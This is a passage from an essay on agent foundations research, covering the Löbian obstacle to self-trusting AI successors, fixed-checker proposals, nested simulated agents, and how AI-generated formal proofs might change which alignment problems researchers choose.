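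A commenter on Demski's project suggested setting the obstacle aside for now by assuming that the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI it trains becomes very powerful. It would be easier to prove things about this case, which the commenter thought described current deep learning. The proposal is a version of Steinhardt's fixed checker. Demski doubted that the assumption was safe, because designers who don't know how the trained system reasons can't rule out agents inside it that have their own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the system would eventually settle into isn't enough either, since that would take too long to matter. The assumption also weakens as AI systems help to improve the learning algorithm, although a company can keep the final decision with people as long as they can follow the proposed changes. Fallenstein's argument about distant successors applies once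 people can no longer follow them.

*The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* makes a different case for the obstacle's importance. A language model can simulate an agent, the simulated agent can simulate another, and so on, and a designer would like a guarantee that covers every level. The post considers whether informal guarantees could be strong enough, or whether designers could limit the depth. Critics had pointed out the option of limiting depth in 2016, since a finite supply of axioms is enough for a finite number of generations. The question about informal guarantees matters more in practice, because nobody has a formal guarantee even for the outermost model, and the obstacle arises only when there is a proof to pass down.

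### When proofs become cheap

AI systems can now also write mathematical proofs. In December 2024 a commenter under Wentworth's essay predicted that AI systems would do best on problems whose answers are easy to verify and whose training data is easy to get, and gave them an even chance of beating people at benchmarks in mathematics and programming by 2028. Proofs in a formal language are among the easiest things to verify, so if the prediction is right, AI will make progress most easily on problems that someone has already stated exactly.

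If AI makes proofs easy to produce, tractability would no longer be a strong reason to choose a problem. MIRI's 2014 agenda required a problem to be concrete enough for immediate progress, and many more problems would meet that requirement. New theorems about ideal agents would also be weaker evidence of insight, since readers would not know whether anybody had to understand something new to produce them. Wei Dai had warned of dozens of papers on Sleeping Beauty that brought nobody closer to a better theory, and AI could write such papers much faster than philosophers did.

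Making proofs easier to produce could also help by letting researchers reject bad definitions sooner. The five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge both came from working out what a plausible rule for choosing implies and reaching an absurd result. If a machine can search a hundred proposed rules for absurd consequences in an afternoon, researchers can concentrate on the few that survive. Finding proofs is also unusually safe to delegate. Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2013 draft that anyone can accept a proof from an untrustworthy source after checking each step, whereas no such check exists for a claim that a definition captures what people mean by "trust" or "agent".

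Demski made about the same distinction when a reader asked whether his project was short of philosophical or mathematical skill. He said he had identified several smaller goals that people could approach as mathematics problems, but that new tiling theorems need new ideas, which take philosophical skill.
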